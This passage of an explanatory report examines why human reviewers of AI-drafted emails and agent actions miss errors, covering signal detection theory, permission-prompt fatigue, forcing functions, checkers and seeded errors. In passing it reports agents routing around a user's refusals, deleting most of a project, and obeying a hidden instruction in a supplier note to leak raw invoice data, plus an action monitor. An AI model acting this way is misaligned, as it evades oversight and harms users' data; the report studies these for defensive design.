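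Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* that searchers also say "nothing there" faster when targets are rare. Some of the effect may come from motor habit, since a person who has pressed the same button many times in a row can press it again before finishing the search. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

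Habituation depends on how many similar requests a person has seen, while the rarity effect depends on what share of them were wrong. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts had both seen many similar requests and learned that dangerous commands rarely appear. An experimenter could separate them by giving some people long sessions with many dangerous commands and others long sessions with few.

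The charity's reviewer will find errors less often if she judges each claim separately than if she judges whole emails. With one claim in 20 false, she should find an error in nearly one in four emails, but she would accept 19 of every 20 claims. The claim-level gate described earlier reduces this problem because it sends her only the claims that the automatic check couldn't support, and a larger share of those should be false.

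### Poorer judgment or a higher threshold

A reviewer who catches fewer errors may have become worse at telling false claims from true ones, or she may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before she stops a claim. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each claim arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. False claims arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some true claims look odd and some false ones look fine. The reviewer stops every claim that arouses more suspicion than her threshold. Her results depend on her discrimination, measured by how far apart the two groups are, and on where she sets the threshold.

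Both can be calculated from her detection rate *H* and her false alarm rate *F*. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. Let *z*(*p*) be the number of standard deviations above the mean of a standard bell curve below which a proportion *p* of cases fall, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

- discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*);
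- the threshold is *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

A higher *d′* means she tells the groups apart better. A higher *c* means she needs more suspicion before she stops a claim.

Suppose the reviewer starts the morning with a detection rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. The table shows two ways her performance could change by the afternoon, applied to 1,000 claims of which 50 are false:

| | Morning | Afternoon, higher threshold | Afternoon, poorer discrimination |
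|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, *d′* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 84% | 50% | 69% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 2% | 31% |
| False claims stopped, of 50 | 42 | 25 | 35 |
| True claims stopped, of 950 | 151 | 22 | 293 |

Her detection rate falls in both cases, but her false alarm rate can show which change has happened. With a higher threshold she stops fewer claims, both true and false, while with poorer discrimination she stops fewer false claims and more true ones. Both changes could also happen together.

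The higher threshold raises the share of claims she judges correctly from 84% to about 95%, but it also raises the number of false claims that reach journalists from eight to 25.

She may not even be making a mistake by her own lights. When false claims are rare, most of the suspicious-looking ones are true, so somebody who simply wants to be right as often as possible should raise her threshold. In signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises total cost is

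*c* = ln[(1 − *b*)/*b* × *k*]/*d′*,

where *b* is the base rate, ln is the natural logarithm, and *k* is the cost of wrongly stopping a true claim divided by the cost of letting a false one through. With a base rate of 5%, a *d′* of 2 and equal costs, the best threshold is about 1.5. At that threshold she would stop only 16 of the 50 false claims. If an escaped error is 19 times as costly as a needless query, the best threshold goes back to 0 and she stops 42. A reviewer whose manager complains about delays, but who never hears from the journalists who received false figures, will probably treat the needless query as the costlier mistake.

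In visual search, rarity mainly changes people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of the images in the rare condition and about half in the other. Rarity raised the threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, and had no reliable effect on discrimination. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices.

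The true effect may be smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Few reviewers get such feedback. The charity learns of an error its reviewer missed only if a journalist complains, so rarity may affect its reviewer less than it affects people in a laboratory.

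Without feedback, reviewers can also start flagging too much when errors become rare. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time, they broadened a category as its members became rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who hasn't seen a false figure for an hour might start striking out accurate sentences because their wording is slightly loose. She would look attentive because she was making as many corrections as before, but she would be correcting loose wording instead of false figures.

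Anthropic reports how often its testers stopped dangerous commands, but not how often they refused harmless ones early and late in the session. Without both rates, nobody can calculate how readily the testers refused commands or how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. The 3% refusal rate from ordinary use can't replace the missing rate, because it comes from different people doing different work, and nobody has established which of the refused commands were harmless.

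### Why people give blanket approval

Many people eventually turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of the users it counted had at some point bypassed Claude Code's permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons. One said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had too many requests to read them all. A third said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything". Others relied on a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can damage. Their case differs from fatigue because they had replaced the prompt with another safeguard.

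In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, so the true figures could be worse. Three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 22% refused to give blanket permission at all.

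Salerno and colleagues warn software companies against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. The warning applies to any tool that proposes standing rules based on past behaviour. If the charity's reviewer has approved 50 emails without changes, the tool might offer to send the next 150 automatically. She may have approved the 50 because they were good, or because she was tired and had an hour left. If she was tired, the permanent rule would be based on her fatigue rather than the quality of the emails.

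Refusing can be tiring as well. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had tried to set. A reviewer who expects the agent to make the same request in a different form has less reason to keep refusing.

Blanket approval can let an agent damage a user's files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files on people's computers, including security weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. One person switched off a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

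These figures don't show how risky blanket approval is, because people report disasters and rarely write about uneventful days. Nobody knows how many users had their approval prompts switched off without any trouble.

In 31 of the reports, some of which also involved blanket approval, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a file called `setup.py` looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. Zhong and colleagues argue that such prompts help push people towards approving everything. Reading a request carefully doesn't help a user who still can't tell whether it is safe. It wouldn't help the charity's reviewer either if her screen asked her to approve "Send draft 57 to Helen Marsh" without showing her the email.

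## Which designs help reviewers catch more, and how to measure it

The number of errors that get past a gate depends on three quantities. If a campaign contains *N* claims, a share *e* of them is wrong, and the reviewer detects a share *d* of the wrong ones, then

expected escaped errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

The charity's 200 emails contain 1,000 claims. Suppose 3% of the claims are wrong, a slightly lower error rate than in the earlier examples. Of the 30 false claims, 21 reach journalists if the reviewer catches 30%, and six if the reviewer catches 80%. Beck's participants caught about 30% of the figures that broke a rule and about 80% of the wrong digits, so the same reviewer could produce either result, depending on the type of error.

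At 30 seconds a claim, checking all 1,000 takes 8.3 hours. The formula assumes that the reviewer checks every claim, that all false claims are equally easy to catch and that she adds no mistakes. If she has time for only half the claims, the detection rate for the whole campaign is half her rate on the ones she reads. The result is also an average, so a campaign with six expected escapes could easily have two or ten.

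A charity can use the same quantities to decide when a check is worth the time. With a 3% base rate and an 80% detection rate, one 30-second check prevents 0.024 errors on average, so it saves time overall if an escaped error creates more than about 21 minutes of work. At a 30% detection rate, the threshold is 56 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation for an AI reviewer of financial statements. It assumes that each lookup takes three minutes and that an escaped error is equivalent to ten hours of work, so making all nine lookups is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts are defective.

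A designer can try to raise *d* by changing what the reviewer sees and does. Several popular ideas have worked less well in experiments than the reasoning behind them would suggest.

### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

A reviewer who sees the tool's figure first may start from it and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. The obvious remedy is to have her decide before she sees the figure.

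*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants gave their own judgment first, and the others gave theirs after confirming or changing the AI's rating.

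In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But when the first group then saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% were right. The figure for the other group at the same step was 34.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three misleading cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

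In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the machine's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right answer. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. If a draft says a council "runs 11 playgrounds" when it runs 14, an outreach reviewer might compromise in the same way by changing it to "runs about a dozen".

The remedy therefore works only if the first judgment affects the decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, with the AI giving a second opinion and a third party settling disagreements. For the charity, the screen could show the council's page and a box for the number of playgrounds the council runs. The reviewer would type 14, and ordinary code would compare her answer with the tool's 11 and hold the email because they differ. She would never see the 11, so it couldn't sway her. A colleague could then settle the difference.

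This design suits figures and dates, but it is slower than clicking "approve" and loses some of the help a correct tool provides. In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's rating first did better on the two cases where it was right, though this advantage was not significant in the larger experiment. The design also can't help if the tool shows the wrong council's page.

### Prompts that force the reviewer to think

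A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They got suggestions from a simulated AI that identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others got the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

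When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing function, 8% with an immediate explanation, and 49% with no AI. Forcing functions therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three forcing functions did about equally well. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, they gave no advantage over explanations.

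People also tended to like the designs less if the designs prevented more mistakes, so an operator who asks reviewers which screen they prefer may end up with the worse one. A 30-second wait before each of the charity's 1,000 claims would add 8.3 hours.

More recent tests on written work are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people used a company document to answer staff questions, with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. The forcing functions included reading the document first and writing an answer before seeing the model's. They improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from made-up content. Some people wrote a correct answer, then added the model's text to it even where the two disagreed. An email edited that way could give Helen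 Marsh two different playground counts.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step. One group got a prompt to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another got a prompt to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third got both prompts, and a fourth got neither.

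In the simple comparison, people prompted to look for assumptions missed fewer faults than people prompted to consider changes, but neither prompt was significantly better than no prompt. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants reversed the order of all four groups, so that looking for assumptions came out worst. It also reversed the comparison between faulty and sound plans, which is what would happen if the model had been set up to predict wrong answers instead of right ones. The prompt about assumptions helped if the model was set up that way, and did harm if it wasn't. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for either prompt.

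### Marking the passages the model is unsure about

If the software highlighted the doubtful parts of an email, the reviewer could focus on those. Many tools could do this with little extra computation, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it produces, and a low probability can be a sign of doubt.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested such marks on 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a model that was wrong on four. One group saw a confidence score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw no marks.

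None of the marks reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The scores for each step made them search the web less and open fewer sources, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. The questions were difficult, which may have hidden some benefit, but an approval gate should lead reviewers to do more outside checking.

Marks can also mislead. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring passages this way, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. The method measures doubt partly by whether a model gives the same answer each time, so it gives the lowest doubt scores to false claims that the model repeats consistently. If the charity's tool subtracts three from 14 every time it reads Eastmoor's page, its answer of 11 will get a low doubt score.

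Highlighting the evidence has a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighted facts helped them work faster but tended to make them believe the answer was right.

Marks based on a visible problem are more promising than marks based on the model's confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight these contradictions. The charity's screen could also mark places where two sources disagree. Nobody has shown how many more errors reviewers would catch with marks like these.

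### Smaller batches

Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, which suggests splitting the charity's 200 emails into batches with breaks between them. But the experiment didn't include breaks, so it can't show whether stopping after 40 emails would restore a reviewer's attention.

A break also can't remove the rarity effect, because errors are just as rare afterward. Smaller batches add little reviewing time, but they lengthen the campaign, and emails approved on Monday may be out of date by Thursday.

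The charity should put the emails in random order in any case. If tiredness lowers the detection rate, random order won't reduce the number of errors reviewers miss, but it will keep the same councils from getting the worst checks in every campaign.

### Approval requests that state the consequence

Some harmful actions look harmless on the approval screen because the evidence against them is in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary.

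Their approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word. Below it are the exact file and recipient, then a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind this statement, which come from a monitor that logs the agent's actions and traces which files it made from which others, without relying on the agent's own account. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it breaks the rule.

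The researchers tested the screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 54 of 120 (45%) | 10 of 120 (8%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 68 of 120 (57%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 23.4 seconds |
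| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 81 of 120 (68%) | 15 of 120 (13%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 91 of 120 (76%) | 17 of 120 (14%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The gain from stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, people who saw the consequence stated approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than those who saw the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

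Refusals of legitimate requests also rose from screen to screen, so some of the gain could have come from people becoming stricter. In signal detection terms, people got better at telling the requests apart (discrimination rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence screen) and needed less suspicion to refuse one (the threshold fell from about 0.8 to 0.2).

The statement of consequence didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 with either the log or the consequence screen. Half of all the requests were forbidden, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see. The experiment also didn't test false statements of consequence, which a trusting reviewer might accept as easily as a wrong playground count.

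The quality of the statements depends on the monitor, which detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When the researchers let it block actions on its own, one agent's forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and the legitimate tasks it finished fell from 104 to 100. These results apply when the monitor has access to everything the agent does.

Two problems with the draft to Marsh depended on facts outside the email: the tool had offered the same exclusive to everyone, and Priya Shah had told her story in confidence. The charity's screen could show "The tool has offered the same exclusive in 199 other emails" and "The sentence about Priya Shah comes from a file marked confidential". The second message would appear only if someone had marked the file. The screen would not reveal the handover of Eastmoor's playgrounds if the tool had never read about it.

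### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, and one's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether the other catches it, the two will both miss 40% × 40% = 16% of errors, so together they catch 84%. Out of 30 false claims, they would miss about five, compared with 12 for one reviewer.

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of them, while half are hard, and each catches 30%. Each reviewer catches 60% of all errors. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. If both read the same incomplete source passage, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

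False alarms add up as well. Two reviewers who each wrongly stop 10% of true claims will stop up to 19% between them. The second full check takes another 8.3 hours.

Combining AI reviewers can catch more errors than using the best one alone, but they may all miss the same kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, which would also have increased with each system added. Two people with the same training may overlap more or less in the errors they catch than these systems did.

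The second reviewer should work without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, because "approved by Tom" could influence her just as an AI's suggestion can. It also helps if she knows things the first reviewer doesn't. Someone from a council's parks department would be more likely to know about the Eastmoor handover than another press officer would.

Comparing two separate reviews also gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one finds 18 errors, the other finds 15, and nine are on both lists. The first reviewer caught nine of the second's 15, or 60%, so her 18 errors are probably about 60% of the total, which would make the total about 30. Together they found 24, leaving about six. If both tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low. The charity could have two people check the same 200 claims to get this estimate without paying for a second review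 of all 1,000.

### An automatic checker before the person

A checker that screens claims before the reviewer sees them can save her time. She can review only the claims it flags, or review them all and give the flagged ones more attention.

AI checkers vary a great deal in accuracy. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 mistakes that a checker had flagged in 60 AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. Flags are less reliable when errors are rare. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests a checker on peer-review comments, 4.8% of which contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that the checker ranked as most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, so only about 10% to 14% of those flags would be right. But each flag identifies the suspected false statement,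 which gives a person something specific to look up.

The main danger is that a pass from the checker makes the reviewer less careful. Let *a* be the share of errors that the checker flags, and *u* the reviewer's detection rate among the errors it passes. If she corrects every error it flags, the combined detection rate is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*. Suppose she catches 60% of errors when working alone:

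| Arrangement | Errors flagged | Share of the rest she catches | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | None | 60% | 60% |
| Good checker, reviewer as careful as before | 70% | 60% | 88% |
| Good checker, reviewer less careful | 70% | 20% | 76% |
| Weak checker, reviewer as careful as before | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Weak checker, reviewer less careful | 40% | 20% | 52% |

In the last case, the charity has paid for a checker and lets more errors through. The errors a checker misses may also be harder than average for a person to catch, which would lower every combined figure in the table.

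This kind of drop in care can be large, as it was for the NHS readers whose AI had failed to mark some cancers. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on emails.

Statements about a tool's record may have a similar effect, at least on AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 5.5 that 3% of the drafts it was checking were defective, but told it to treat such claims as unverified. It made seven fewer lookups, and the share of defects it missed rose by 17.5 percentage points. Checking less was sensible under the prices in its instructions if the 3% figure was true. A wrong error rate on the approval screen could therefore do harm even when the reviewer responds to it rationally.

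The charity's screen should give reasons for its flags and leave the other claims without a green tick. The reviewer should also check some of the unflagged claims. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the benefit by simulating errors in the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target, even with an AI that found every detectable error. When the AI was less sensitive but unflagged cases also got ordinary review, 25 did. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumed detection rates.

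Operators can also prevent an automatic check from approving outreach on its own. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set Anthropic's classifier not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website.

### Seeded errors

The charity can measure its own reviewer's detection rate, which these remedies don't reveal, by planting known mistakes among the claims and counting how many she stops. Airports already do this with software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

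Suppose the charity plants 20 false claims and the reviewer catches 12. The best estimate of her detection rate is 60%, but 20 is a small number. The Wilson interval, a standard way of giving a plausible range for a proportion, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 39% to 78%. If she had caught 60 of 100, it would run from about 50% to 69%.

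The result also helps estimate the number of real errors. If she found 18 real errors during the same review, and those were 60% of the total, there were about 30 and she missed about 12. Using the ends of the interval instead of 60%, she could have missed as few as five or as many as 29. These estimates let the charity judge the reviewer's care separately from the tool's reliability.

The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of different strengths in research papers and found that most AI reviewers caught more of the blatant ones. Beck's participants caught far more wrong digits than rule errors, so a charity that plants only typing mistakes will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It should copy mistakes its tool has made, in roughly the same proportions. It should also include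 omissions, for example by removing a sentence about a handover from a correct draft.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. Adding 20 to the charity's 1,000 claims raises the error rate from 3% to almost 5%. This may keep the reviewer more alert, which helps if the charity always plants errors. If it plants them only during an annual test, it will overestimate how well she does for the rest of the year.

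A planted error must never reach a journalist. The software should put the error in a copy of the email that has no working address, and keep a list of these copies hidden from both the reviewer and the agent. The sending program should refuse to send anything on the list. If the reviewer approves a copy, the program records a miss and shows her the correct email as a new request. Her approval can't carry over, because the correct text has a different fingerprint. The error must also stay out of the agent's notes, or the agent might repeat it when a journalist writes back.

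Reviewers should know that the charity plants errors, but not where. The charity should also count how many true claims they stop.

Operators can use the same method to compare two approval screens, but they need many more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, they need about 80 planted errors for each screen. A small charity would need several campaigns to collect that many results, while a company that sells outreach software could collect them from its customers in a few days.

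### How the charity could spend four hours

Suppose the charity has one reviewer for four hours, less than half the time she would need to check every claim. A checker flags 100 of the 1,000 claims, including 21 of the 30 false ones, and passes the other nine. This is a detection rate of 70%, between the results for GPT-5 on legal citations and for the checker in *To Err Is Human*. Standing rules of the kind Yan tested already block offers of an exclusive and anything from confidential files. The reviewer could divide her time like this:

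| Task | Items | Time for each | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read through the whole target list | 200 people | 6 seconds | 20 |
| Examine targets with a namesake, an old role or a possible opt-out | 30 people | 60 seconds | 30 |
| Check the claims that the checker flagged | 100 claims | 60 seconds | 100 |
| Check passed claims that involve a calculation or an old source | 80 claims | 30 seconds | 40 |
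| Check seeded errors, mixed in with both groups of claims | 20 claims | 45 seconds | 15 |
| Read complete messages, chosen at random | 25 emails | 60 seconds | 25 |
| Look for replies, phone calls and news just before sending | The whole campaign | | 10 |
| Total | | | 240 |

The reviewer checks the targets first because time she spends checking the claims in an email to the wrong person is wasted. Reading the whole list also lets her notice patterns, such as a dozen people from the same newspaper.

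If she corrects 80% of the false claims that the checker flagged, she stops about 17. Suppose four of the nine false claims it passed are among the 80 claims she looks at next, and she catches 60% of those four. That adds two or three, so about 11 false claims escape. If she had instead spent all four hours going through the claims in order at 30 seconds each, with the same 60% detection rate, she would have reached 480 claims and stopped about nine false ones. About 21 would have escaped, and she would not have looked at any targets.

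A reviewer who reads the 25 complete messages will probably find a problem that appears in most of the emails, such as an angry opening, but is unlikely to find a misleading omission about one council, because each email has a one in eight chance of being included.

If eleven false claims are still too many, the charity could lower *N*, which doesn't depend on the reviewer's alertness. Leaving last year's upkeep costs and the date of the budget vote out of every email would cut the campaign from 1,000 claims to 600. At the same base rate, 18 of those would be false before review, and the reviewer would have more time to check each claim.
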